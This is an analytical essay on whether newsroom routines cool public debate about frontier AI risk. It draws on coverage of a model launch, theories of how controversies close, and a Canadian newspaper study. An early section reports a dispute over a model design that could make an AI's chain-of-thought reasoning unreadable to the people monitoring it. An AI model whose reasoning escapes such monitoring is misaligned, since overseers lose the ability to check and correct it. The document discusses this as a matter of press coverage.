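# How routine journalism cools public debate about frontier AI risks

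## The claim and what would have to be true

Frontier AI risk means large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Researchers, executives and politicians disagree publicly about how likely such harm is and what to do about it. Some media scholars argue that ordinary journalism cools these disagreements even without censorship. In their account, reporters quote the usual experts, editors run the story as business news, and coverage moves on to other topics while the people in the dispute still disagree. Other critics argue nearly the opposite, that the press frightens the public about AI well beyond what the evidence supports.

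### One model, two stories

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026), published that day in the business magazine Fortune, described an argument over the model's design. Companies monitor their AI agents partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out as it works. Several researchers feared that Astra's design would set a precedent and that rival companies would extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards non-profit, wrote that if the first press reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". Jakub Pachocki,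 OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and he blamed the reporting for undue alarm.

On the same day, the trade news site SiliconANGLE covered the launch in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026). The article reported that Astra scored 98% on a set of mathematics problems that take most human mathematicians several weeks each, that OpenAI would give $1 billion in credits to organisations in its cybersecurity programme, and that ordinary customers would get access within days. It also reported that OpenAI rates the model a "critical" hacking risk under its own framework and had delayed the release by several weeks to build safeguards. But OpenAI is the article's only source on the model, and it does not mention the argument over monitoring.

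Neither reporter made an error in doing this. They had different assignments, and the natural source for a launch story is the company launching the product. Kahn's magazine also ran a product story that day (Fortune, 2026), with benchmark scores and the thoughts of OpenAI's president on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or the "AGI era".

The contrast should not carry too much weight, because the dispute did reach the public. A day later, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) presented it to a large general audience, though three of the four people it named were OpenAI's own leaders. If the cooling claim is true, coverage of the second kind should vastly outnumber coverage of the first across thousands of other stories in the following months, and the argument about monitoring should fade from the news without being settled.

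### The claim and its vocabulary

In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) ask why Canada's established newspapers did not normally convey the controversy over AI found in research and policy debates. They argue that routine dealings between journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments build up and promote the country's AI industry, and that this cools debate about the technology's merits. They call the process "freezing out" and its product a "cold controversy". Their shorter piece for general readers, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023), reports that Ottawa launched a national AI strategy in 2017 and that public funding has since passed $1 billion. The government was therefore an investor in AI as well as a source for reporters covering it.

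A controversy, in this literature, is a public dispute in which people with some standing disagree about facts, values or what to do. The argument over Astra qualifies. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recounts that Pachocki was one of about forty people who wrote a July 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well humans can monitor their models. Others came from Redwood Research, the employer of Ryan Greenblatt, one of Astra's prominent critics. The two camps had agreed on the principle, but they now disagreed about a fact (how much of Astra's reasoning remained visible) and about what to do (whether the industry needed a binding standard).

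News routines are the habits by which newsrooms choose, source, assign and drop stories. Examples are covering a product on launch day, calling the company for comment, giving AI stories to the business desk, and moving on after a week without a new event. These routines exist because a small staff has to fill a site by a deadline, and they usually work. The claim that they cool debate does not assume that anyone acts in bad faith.

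A frame signals to readers what kind of issue a story is about. An economic frame presents AI as a matter of growth, jobs, markets or competition. Franzen's VentureBeat article *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) adopts this frame within a few lines. He reports OpenAI's view that Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, which the company defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and calls this unusually consequential. He then writes that, for enterprises, the more immediate point may be that employees can stop using a mouse and keyboard.

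Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Someone may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and still rank it well below rent and health care when a pollster asks about the country's problems. The cooling claim is far more about salience than about belief.

A dispute cools when it loses visibility or participants in the news while the disagreement persists. If new evidence had convinced Astra's critics, the silence afterwards would be a sign of good editing rather than cooling. Sociologists of science use a separate term, closure, for the end of a controversy, whether or not anyone settled it.

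### Four links

In its full form the claim runs from the newsroom to the statute book, and each step needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What must be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Routines and coverage | Habits of sourcing, assigning and dropping stories shape what the press publishes about AI | Interviews with reporters and editors; comparisons of newsrooms that work differently |
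| Coverage and the dispute | Stories leave the dispute out, or stop following it while it is still live | Content analysis (systematic coding of texts to count sources, topics and frames) over several years, beside a separate record of what experts still dispute |
| The dispute and public priorities | People who see less of the dispute rank AI risk lower among public problems | Experiments that vary what people read; polls set against the volume of coverage |
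| Public priorities and policy | Officials do less because few voters rank the issue high | Legislative records and the timing of laws; comparison with other issues of high and low salience |

Someone who gave each of the four links a 70% chance of holding, assuming the ones before it held, should give the whole chain only about a 24% chance. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why good evidence at one end of the chain does little to support the other. Dandurand and his co-authors interviewed journalists and used software to find recurring topics in five newspapers. Their study therefore provides evidence about newsrooms and what they print. It does not measure what Canadian voters cared about, or what Parliament would have done if the press had been livelier.

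Each link also has a competing explanation. Coverage may neglect AI disputes because the subject is hard and readers click on other stories, in which case a newsroom with quite different habits would publish much the same thing. Interviews can help test this, though reporters don't always describe their own habits accurately. A count of articles alone cannot establish omission, because coverage could fall either when experts reach agreement or when editors lose interest. Establishing omission also requires an independent measure of expert disagreement, such as papers, open letters or surveys of researchers.

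Journalism's effect on public priorities is even harder to establish, because people learn about AI from many places. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction reached the mainstream conversation. Research on news effects also gives reason to expect a modest effect. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that audiences rarely adopt a news frame wholesale, and that the effect varies with education, personal values and experience of the topic. The volume of coverage may matter more. The review also cites work on "media storms", periods when one topic takes up a substantial share of the news and can shape public and political debate.

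With policy, the main difficulty is working out which way the influence runs. Vicsek and colleagues describe it running both ways: elite newspapers can influence officials' reasoning, while public and private organisations give the press leads and can steer its agenda through public relations. If the press rarely covers AI risks and the legislature does little about them, the legislature's inaction may be the cause, since reporters have less to write about when nobody holds hearings. Officials can also act on matters that hardly any voters think about, so a low ranking in the polls does not by itself mean that few laws will be passed.

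### The claim that the press inflames

The rival claim, that news coverage is too alarmist about AI, is at least as old as the present AI boom. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Nielsen, reports that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained to the Guardian of an "AI misinformation epidemic", and that technologists privately call the coverage relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls the pattern the "AI panic". In her account, journalists play up the possible extinction of humanity and so draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and the environmental cost of computing. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% dealt with helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. After weighing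 the research, however, Nielsen concludes that coverage is mostly positive and led by industry.

The rival claim returned with some force in September 2026. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the technology industry of talking the press into doomsday stories with almost no connection to reality. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thought that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. He thought that some of what the former Anthropic employee whose warnings had started the coverage said was true and some was speculation, and that the media too rarely distinguished between them.

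Both claims could be right about different periods. Years of product news may cool a dispute, and a few weeks of alarm may then overheat it before it cools again. Both could also be right about different risks. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and military AI. On that view, the press exaggerates one danger while neglecting others. Something similar may hold within frontier risk, where television covers extinction but rarely covers whether people can follow a model's reasoning.

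The two camps also overlap more than they seem to, since Bode's complaint is that journalists took their lead from the industry, and so is much of the Canadian complaint. A press that relies on company sources will sound confident when executives are selling and frightened when they are warning. Dependence on industry could therefore produce both patterns, so evidence that reporters rely on company sources does not show which one the coverage follows.

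The two claims do conflict when they concern the same risk in the same months, but they are hard to compare because they measure coverage against different things. To test for cooling, researchers compare coverage with the level of disagreement among experts, which they can observe. Testing for exaggeration would mean comparing coverage with the true size of the danger, which is what the experts disagree about. A count of alarming headlines can show that the tone is dark, but not that it is too dark. A single broadcast can both cool the debate and exaggerate the danger if it tells viewers that they may not be alive in five years and leaves out the people who think otherwise.

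### Dates, and the age of the evidence

A few dates help in placing the studies.

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories include leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
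- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Later summits follow in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), none of them with "safety" in its title.
- **September 2026:** Days after the Astra launch, Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. It draws more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backs him publicly and puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

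Much of the research on AI in the news covers the period before the first of these dates. *Entraîner l'actualité*, the full report by the Canadian team of Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, covers 2012 to 2021. Vicsek and colleagues published their study in January 2026, but the 208 articles they coded, from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, ran between July 2021 and June 2022. They found a cautious tone and a focus on everyday uses, with warmer coverage when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. This is evidence against the idea that the press simply promotes AI, but it comes from a lull. AI coverage in those papers had peaked in 2019 and then declined, and the great surge came in 2023.

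These studies also cover AI of every kind. They count a story about hospital software or a warehouse robot the same as one about a frontier model, but a story that treats hospital software as an economic matter leaves out no dispute about extinction. Findings about whom reporters call probably apply to current coverage better than findings about tone, since sourcing habits outlast particular products. Since ChatGPT, there has been so much coverage that most analyses look only at headlines or parts of articles, as Vicsek and colleagues point out. The results conflict, with some analyses finding more emphasis on risk than before and one preprint finding that positive coverage still dominates. Headlines also reveal little about whom a reporter quoted and whether any of those people disagreed, which the cooling claim depends on.

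## How disputes end without being settled

When newspapers stop covering a dispute, readers learn very little about how it ended. The two sides may have agreed, a regulator may have ruled, or the people involved may have moved on to other work. Philosophers and sociologists of science have classified these endings, mostly by studying disputes among scientists and engineers. Political scientists have separately tried to explain why newspapers include some voices in a debate and leave out others. The claim that routine journalism cools public debate combines ideas from both bodies of research.

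Suppose a company called Northfield plans to release a model called Lark. Eight outside biologists who tried an early version warn that Lark would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Northfield's testers reply that it offers such a person little more help than a good library does. The sides disagree about a fact (how much help Lark gives) and about a choice (how much help is too much). Newspapers cover the dispute for two weeks and then stop.

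### Agreement, authority and loss of interest

In a chapter of Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies* (1987), the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways that scientific controversies end, which he called resolution, closure and abandonment. In a resolution, the participants come to agree because of evidence and argument. In a closure, something other than the merits of the case ends the dispute, such as an authority's ruling or a funder's withdrawal of money. In an abandonment, the participants lose interest, retire or die, and the question stays open. Sociologists use "closure" for any ending, so "imposed closure" is a clearer name for McMullin's narrower idea.

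A trial that Northfield and the biologists agreed on would settle the dispute over Lark. Two hundred untrained volunteers would attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous laboratory work, half using Lark and half using an ordinary search engine. If the two groups did equally well and seven of the eight biologists said publicly that they had been wrong, newspaper readers would see a final story that reported the result and quoted the critics who had changed their minds.

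In an imposed closure, a ministry approves the release on the basis of Northfield's own tests. The reader sees a headline about the approval, perhaps with a line from a disappointed biologist, and no further coverage. An abandonment produces no final story. The biologists' grant runs out, two of them take other jobs, Northfield releases a newer model, and nobody repeats the tests.

Article counts would follow much the same curve in all of these cases. A reporter could tell the cases apart by calling the biologists again six months later, but few newsrooms have time to do this.

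McMullin's scheme requires someone to sort the reasons that bear on the merits from those that do not. If Northfield paid for the trial, and one biologist gave way partly because she was tired of arguing, the dispute ended for both kinds of reason. Many sociologists of science refuse to sort the reasons at all. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) treats the success or failure of a body of knowledge as something for sociology, not epistemology, to explain. The cooling claim can avoid most of this argument because it requires only that people with standing continue to disagree after the coverage stops. A researcher can check this by asking them, without judging whether those who changed their minds had good reasons.

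### Declaring the problem solved, or replacing it

Pinch and Bijker studied how a technology settles into a standard form, with the bicycle as their main example. In their account, a problem disappears when the groups who care about the technology see it as solved, whether or not anyone has solved it in the ordinary sense.

A dispute can sometimes end because someone declares the problem solved, which is called rhetorical closure. The high-wheeled bicycles of the nineteenth century were notoriously dangerous, and an advertisement for a lower bicycle, the Facile, promised "almost absolute safety". Engineers of the time knew that its height and the rider's forward position still caused problems.

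Their example from physics is more instructive. In 1967 the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke claimed to have observed that the Sun is slightly flattened at the poles. This threatened Einstein's general theory of relativity, because a flattened Sun could account for part of an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and physicists regarded the theory's explanation of that oddity as one of its great successes. By 1974 his opponents had published eighteen major theoretical papers against him. Then Henry Hill made a new measurement that contradicted Dicke's. The scientific press gave it wide attention, and whenever the question came up, physicists cited Hill to show that Dicke was wrong. According to Pinch and Bijker, nobody explored the possible loopholes in Hill's experiment. They add that his result mattered more to physicists at large than to the "core set", the few specialists who were disputing the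 question.

This case is more relevant to journalism than the bicycle, because press attention helped end the dispute by making one finding famous. Specialists can keep arguing in such a situation while everyone else believes the matter is over. The case also shows that such endings are not always mistaken, since later measurements have found the Sun very nearly round and general relativity still explains Mercury's orbit.

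In Lark's case, Northfield publishes a ninety-page safety evaluation, and its chief executive announces that testing has answered the biologists' concerns. The biologists object that the testers skipped the hardest laboratory steps. Reporters on deadline put the same sentence in every later story, saying that Northfield's tests found no significant risk. It usually appears around the ninth paragraph, where readers see the disputed finding presented as settled fact.

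A dispute can also end when people start asking a different question, which Pinch and Bijker call closure by redefinition of the problem. Dunlop promoted the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem, the general public found the tyre ugly and funny, and most engineers thought it a monstrosity. Then someone fitted it to a racing bicycle, and it outpaced all rivals. The cyclists and the public accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, although nobody had persuaded them about vibration.

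Something similar happens to Lark if a minister describes it as the country's answer to a foreign competitor and hospitals announce that it speeds up drug research. The argument shifts to who gets access first and at what price. Lark gets more coverage than it did during the original quarrel, but none of it mentions viruses. A researcher would have to code the frames and sources of the stories, as well as count them, to detect this ending.

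Pinch and Bijker looked at only two mechanisms and asked for research into others. They found no close parallel to redefinition in the solar case, but they thought that ignoring a problem, or moving on, was related to it. They also speculated that redefinition works better in technology than in science because technology involves more groups. Frontier AI involves a great many (developers, customers, investors, ministries, trade unions), so their conjecture would lead us to expect a good deal of redefinition there. But they based it on a handful of cases, and AI, unlike the bicycle, has not settled into a final design. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later account of the approach, describes closure as the point at which design changes stop and the artefact takes its final form. AI companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement gives critics an occasion to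 reopen the argument. The dispute over Lark might end in June and start again with Lark 2 in October.

### Hot and cold situations

The vocabulary of temperature comes largely from the French sociologist Michel Callon, who used it in a 1998 essay on economic externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it. A buyer and a seller can make a deal only if they ignore most of the world. Callon called this "framing", which has little to do with the framing of news stories. He called effects that the deal leaves out, such as pollution from a factory, "overflows". *Leaks and overflows*, a study of participation in environmental governance, uses both ideas to describe how people challenge an established way of defining an issue.

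In a cold situation the parties quickly agree on what the harmful side effects are, who causes them and who suffers, so they can measure the damage and negotiate over it. In a hot situation they agree on none of this, and Stassart and Whatmore (2003), in *Metabolising risk*, quote Callon's description of a state in which "everything becomes controversial" and the list of actors keeps growing. Their example is Belgian food. In 1989 the country's consumer association exposed the use of banned hormones in beef cattle, and the following year it put the chance of finding hormone residues in an industrial steak at one in five. To calm the public and support the beef market, the government introduced an official certification scheme in 1992, modelled partly on a contract that a farmers' cooperative already used. Scares over mad cow disease and dioxin in animal feed made the subject controversial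 again later in the decade. Stassart and Whatmore also observe that the urgency of food safety rose and fell with media attention, but people continued to associate battery chickens with hormones. The public can therefore remember a risk after the press stops covering it.

Cooling a dispute, in Callon's sense, can be an achievement. Suppose the government, Northfield and the biologists agree on a standard test for models like Lark, a permitted limit and a fund to pay for any damage. Each spring they argue about the limit in a committee, and readers see one short news item about it. Coverage has fallen sharply and the parties still disagree, but about much less than before, and they have somewhere to pursue the disagreement.

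McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, use "cold" more critically. They describe AI as often a "cold controversy", in which a presumed consensus keeps dissent and debate out of print. Callon's parties have really agreed, whereas here journalists and officials take agreement for granted. The freezing-out thesis uses "cold" in this critical sense. But McKelvey and colleagues do not think the press is always quiet. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments framed months of coverage, and they connect it with a turn towards doomsday in the established media.

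Dandurand and colleagues define the closure of a controversy as the moment when a debate subsides and no longer merits reporting, and they find that the news cycle influences when this happens. They give the example of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company whose scandals only briefly interrupted the praise for a new industrial revolution. The definition suits a study of newspapers, but under it a controversy closes whenever newspapers drop it, so closure cannot be used as evidence that they dropped it too soon.

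In 2024 the sociologist Noortje Marres and her colleagues called AI a "super-controversy", in which disputes about many particular systems merge into a dispute about AI itself. At a London workshop recorded in Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), experts had already raised structural problems with general-purpose AI, such as its lack of transparency, as well as particular uses such as facial recognition in schools. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with experts in Britain, France, Germany and Canada between 2021 and 2023 about the disputes of the previous decade. Disputes over recommendation algorithms and image recognition stayed tied to specific topics and often involved organised groups with a demonstrable stake. Disputes over generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, spread thinly over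 many topics. The researchers call this a shift from "deep" to "wide" controversies, and think wide ones make democratic accountability harder.

A broader controversy about AI could displace the dispute over Lark. Readers might see a panel argue every week about whether AI will save or ruin humanity, without anyone mentioning whether Lark helps people make viruses. A count of articles about AI and controversy would still show more debate about AI than ever. Poletti and colleagues did not establish how often this happens, because they asked experts to identify disputes and did not measure newspaper coverage.

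*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, a preprint responding to the debate over the super-controversy, treats the public argument about AI in the media more as a displaced political conflict than as a controversy about science and technology. If that is right, a survey of what experts dispute would miss much of what the public is angry about. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how AI came to be seen as a single thing, however many controversies it causes. People can argue fiercely about "AI" for years without questioning that assumption.

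### Why newspapers follow official disagreement

These theories are mostly about the people in a dispute. In 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis to explain what happens to disputes in newspapers.

Bennett's account starts from reporters' daily need for authoritative material, which government readily supplies. Officials hold briefings, return calls and have the power to act on what they say. Quoting them is also easy to defend, since voters elected many of them. Reporters and editors therefore come to treat the range of opinion inside government as the range of reasonable opinion, and they match, or "index", the voices in their stories to it. Outsiders appear mainly when they express a view that some officials already hold. Those whose views no official shares appear rarely, or appear as protesters rather than as parties to the argument. He predicts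 that debate in the news will narrow when officials agree and widen when they split, even if expert and public opinion stays the same.

Bennett tested this on the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Critical opinion in the paper followed opposition in Congress and declined when that opposition collapsed, although polls showed most Americans were against the funding. He argued that deferring to elected officials makes democratic sense unless their debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or their own conduct is in doubt.

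Coverage of Lark could depend heavily on whether politicians disagree about its release. If the government and the opposition both want it, news stories quote Northfield and a minister, and perhaps one biologist near the end. If the opposition's health spokeswoman takes up the warning and calls a hearing, the same eight biologists are on the front page within days, even though they have published nothing new.

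Bennett's main case was foreign policy, where officials control most of the information. In AI, companies control it, and reporters treat executives and famous researchers as authorities alongside ministers. Extended to these people, Bennett's hypothesis predicts that coverage of extinction will widen when lab heads voice fear of it, as they did in the one-sentence statement of May 2023, and narrow when they stop. Reporters' habit of following authorities could then produce both quiet years and alarmed ones. The extended hypothesis also predicts that the argument over monitoring Astra, whose critics included people at non-profits and think tanks, would last in the news only if legislators or rival companies took it up.

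The extension is hard to test. AI's leading figures disagree about nearly everything, so a researcher who chooses after the fact which of them count as elites can explain any pattern of coverage. To test it fairly, the researcher has to choose them beforehand. Unplanned events are another complication. Steven Livingston and Bennett later found that events such as disasters increasingly generated stories in CNN's international coverage without official prompting, although officials remained prominent in the reporting that followed. A resignation from an AI company could start coverage in the same way.

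### What would count as cooling

Testing whether journalism cools a dispute requires a separate record of how much experts disagree. That record cannot come from the people newspapers quote, because the disagreement would then seem to vanish if reporters stopped calling the critics. Repeated surveys of the same researchers would be best, since a critic who loses her grant may stop publishing papers and open letters without changing her mind.

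Researchers also have to specify whose disagreement matters. *Is Climate Change Controversial* (2017), a computer-science paper, treats controversy as a quantity with several possible dimensions, including importance and contention within a given population. It reports that previous researchers struggled to get people to agree on which topics are controversial. Asking readers to mark the controversial stories would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring disagreement.

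A simple measure of contention is the chance that two people picked at random from a group disagree. If a share *p* of the group answers yes to a question and everybody else answers no, the chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). An even split gives 50%, a 90–10 split gives 18%, and a 98–2 split gives about 4%. Suppose stories about Lark fall from forty a month to two. If biosecurity researchers move from an even split to 60–40, contention drops only from 50% to 48%, and the drop in coverage looks like cooling. If they move to 98–2, newspapers probably cut their coverage because the experts had mostly stopped disagreeing.

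| Coverage | Disagreement among experts | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Persists | Cooling |
| Holds steady or rises, but sources narrow to the company and officials | Persists | Cooling, which a count of articles would miss |
| Falls | Shrinks, and former critics explain what persuaded them | Resolution, which counts against cooling |
| Falls, then returns with the critics in it when new evidence appears | Persists | Mostly against cooling: editors were waiting for news |
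| Stays high, with a wide range of sources | Persists | Against cooling |
| Rises | Shrinks towards the view that the risk is small | Evidence that the press inflames |

The fourth row matters because every news story fades, even when the dispute continues, so a fall in coverage after two weeks shows very little. It would mean more if the biologists published a second, better study six months later and no newspaper mentioned it. Even then, ordinary newsroom habits might not be the cause, since a war or an election could have filled the paper that week. Comparing newspapers that work differently in the same week would help tell these explanations apart.

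### How much coverage is enough

Calling a lack of coverage "cooling" suggests that the dispute deserved more attention than it got. Specialists disagree about many things that newspapers don't follow, such as how to classify beetles or date manuscripts, and hardly anyone accuses the press of suppressing those disputes. An editor could fairly ask why AI risk is different.

Cold fusion shows that the problem is real. In 1989 two chemists announced they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed, and most physicists turned away, but a small community carried on. *Gatekeeping* (2026) examines the episode as a case of how scientists decide what counts as science. It draws on the physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides and in 1994 called the field "pariah science". It leaves open the possibility that the early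 experiments were a stumbling start to a legitimate new science. Coverage collapsed and some trained people still disagree, so by the bare definition the debate has cooled, though most physicists would say newspapers were right to lose interest.

The contention measure handles this case better because it gives a very low score to a field where almost everyone agrees. But the case also shows a weakness in the measure. If a profession drives dissenters out, it will look nearly unanimous partly because they have left. The same would happen in a survey of AI experts that counted only people still working at the leading laboratories.

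Munk et al. (2024), in *Beyond artificial intelligence controversies*, support the objection with evidence about AI itself. They studied what algorithms do in the scientific literature and found that researchers rarely blame algorithms for problems. When researchers do, they typically present other algorithms as the solution. Munk et al. conclude that coverage better informed by experts would be less sensational and more attentive to particular situations, but would be unlikely to present AI as especially controversial. This counts against the view that newspapers are hiding a widespread dispute in the journals. It is weaker evidence about frontier risk, because many scientific papers use algorithms only as tools, and a paper on crop yields has no reason to discuss the loss of human control. Warnings about the most capable models often appear in open letters and resignation posts, which a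 study of the scientific literature would not capture.

One reply to the objection is to use "cooling" only to describe a gap between coverage and disagreement, without judging whether the gap is bad. People who disagree about AI could then use the same tests. But scholars would have to give up the criticism that attracted many of them to the subject, and they seldom do. Dandurand and colleagues, for example, end their report with recommendations, which make sense only if the coverage fell short of some standard.

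Another reply is that a small chance of catastrophe deserves more attention than a large chance of inconvenience. But people disagree about the size of the chance, and someone who thinks it negligible will reject that standard. The reply is stronger if it relies on what the companies have said. Their chief executives signed the May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics. An editor can take them at their word and ask whether the paper covers AI as seriously as it covers pandemics. Critics such as Bode answer that the industry talked the press into its doomsday stories, but that is a good reason to investigate the executives' claims rather than drop the subject.

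Marres and her colleagues state their standard openly. The London workshop asked how to get from the AI controversies "we have" to the ones "we need". In *The Shape-Shifter*, Gobbo, Marres and colleagues developed a method for experts in Britain to evaluate AI disputes together, using physical materials and guided by the same question. But the answer depends partly on who is on the panel. These researchers consult experts on AI and society, and Poletti and colleagues see distinctive democratic potential in deep disputes about systems already in use. A panel with those priorities might decide that the public needs less argument about extinction, so anyone who wants more coverage of frontier risk cannot simply adopt their standard.

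A more promising approach is to leave open how much coverage is right and look at what makes coverage change. In the indexing version of Lark, the evidence is the same whether or not the health spokeswoman takes up the warning, yet the newspaper calls the biologists only if she does. Something other than the merits of the warning therefore changed the coverage, and one can establish that without knowing how much attention Lark deserved. This approach suits a claim about newsroom habits, which concerns the causes of coverage, but it doesn't show whether coverage should increase or decrease. The newspaper may have neglected Lark when the spokeswoman didn't take up the warning or made too much of it when she did, and someone who believes that the press inflames fear of AI could cite the same evidence.

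## Interviews with AI reporters and the Canadian newspaper study

In Canada, Dandurand and colleagues asked 14 journalists how newsroom habits might change what the public hears about AI. They also used software to analyze 7,244 articles that five publications printed between 2012 and 2021. The term "freezing out" comes from the same project.

### How the study worked

In June 2021 the team listed about 60 people who had covered AI for established Canadian media. That summer they interviewed 14 of them by video for one to two hours each, using the same 19 questions. Seven worked in English and seven in French. Six had staff jobs, six were freelancers and two had moved to universities. Only one was a woman and all but one were white, which the researchers thought typical of reporters on this beat.

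The articles came from La Presse and Le Devoir in French, and from the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and the magazine Maclean's in English. The team wanted to include 13 outlets but could not afford the archives. One program counted how often the names of people and organisations appeared. Another grouped articles that used similar words, and the researchers then read the articles closest to the centre of each group. The searches also returned many irrelevant articles. "IA" is the French abbreviation for AI, so the French search returned stories about iA, a Quebec financial group, and reviews of video games. The researchers left these in.

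### What the newspapers printed

Dandurand and colleagues write in their summary that nearly 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages. Their detailed count is only 33% (1,108 of 3,318 articles), and they advise caution even about that. At Le Devoir, 22.5% of the articles ran in business and about 14% in technology and science. Subtracting Le Devoir's articles from the total leaves La Presse with about 39% in business, so neither newspaper reached 45%. The 33% figure is safer but may still be too high, because stories about a financial group called iA would naturally run in the business section. The English archive did not record sections, so nobody could repeat the count there. Business was still the most common section for AI stories in the two French papers. In both languages, articles about finance, the economy and AI funding (2,526) outnumbered those about uses such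 as health care, gadgets and transport (2,010).

Computer scientists were the main experts in the coverage. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who helped develop modern AI, appeared in 344 articles, and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto appeared in 117. Yves Gingras, a Montreal historian of science who thinks the press fell for the AI boom, appeared in seven. Over ten years, the Terminator was mentioned 79 times, and no researcher from the critical study of AI was mentioned as many as 40 times.

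The 344 articles that mention Bengio are less than 5% of the total, and the software recorded mentions, not what anyone said. The team also cites an earlier project in which some of its members found Bengio in 93% of La Presse's AI articles. That figure cannot describe this larger collection, because even if all 344 articles had run in La Presse, they would make up only 15% of the newspaper's articles in the collection.

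These newspapers barely featured scholars who study surveillance or biased software, but their reporters already had contact with the scientists who would later give the most prominent warnings about extinction. Bengio and Hinton both signed the extinction statement of May 2023. The only critical voice to appear regularly was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and he had warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

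Public money drew little scrutiny. In 2018 the federal government promised up to $950 million to five "superclusters", groups of companies and universities, including an AI cluster to be run by a Montreal consortium called Scale AI. The articles on the plan that Dandurand and colleagues cite all use the same quotation, in which the innovation minister compares it to Silicon Valley. Few of the journalists mentioned Scale AI, and none questioned the close ties between universities, companies and government. One explained that reporters write about the company that receives the money and seldom about whoever controls the funding. Criticism appeared mostly in opinion columns. The columnist Konrad Yakabuski, for example, predicted that the superclusters would fail.

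Newspapers came to criticise AI mainly in terms of ethics. In 2018 a group in Montreal published a declaration on responsible AI with ten principles, including privacy, fairness and prudence, which organisations could adopt voluntarily. The interviewees thought the press had covered ethics well, and one said perhaps too much. The researchers object that the language of ethics suited organisations that preferred voluntary principles to legislation, and that it crowded out the question of whether Canada needed binding rules. This resembles the closure by redefinition that Pinch and Bijker described, although the evidence here is the researchers' reading of the articles, not a count. Newspapers did print calls for legislation, mostly about surveillance and personal data.

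One dispute in the study did not cool. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition to develop part of Toronto's waterfront as a "smart" district full of sensors. The press followed the argument over residents' data until the company abandoned the project in 2020. Opponents kept the story going by giving reporters new events to cover: the company's privacy adviser resigned, residents organised under the slogan #BlockSidewalk, and a civil liberties association sued three levels of government. On this evidence, a dispute about frontier AI would last longer if its critics could bring lawsuits or local campaigns as well as arguments.

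Debate about the ethics of self-driving cars, by contrast, faded after 2018. The researchers suggest this was because the cars had not arrived as promised, which is a fair reason for an editor to lose interest.

### One story, from assignment to drawer

An experienced technology reporter told Dandurand and colleagues about a story that he wrote and then held back. Companies such as Element AI, a Montreal start-up that Bengio had co-founded, had been telling journalists about the small miracles of AI, and the reporter's boss assigned three journalists to find examples in Quebec's factories, assuming that there were some. Most of the other interviewees chose their own subjects by asking themselves whether readers would be interested, and said that editors rarely dictated an angle. A reporter who guesses that readers do not care how the police use facial recognition will never propose the story,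 so no editor has to turn it down.

Blottière's (2022) master's thesis, *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées*, draws on the same 14 interviews and quotes a journalist who was franker about this stage. The journalist said that novelty works in the media, so they looked for a "buzz word" that nobody knew, asked experts about it and ended up going further than the facts. They knew that some of the technology was not really AI, but they got a lot of use out of the label.

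The desk that covers AI also affects which disputes get reported. La Presse once set up a technology section with its own reporters, but it did not attract advertisers, and after a few months the paper moved the subject into its business pages. One interviewee said the business desk wants to know which technology companies have raised money, which executives have left and who is in charge. A safety dispute can get coverage there if it threatens a company's sales or share price, but a dispute about whether the public should accept some risk is harder to fit in.

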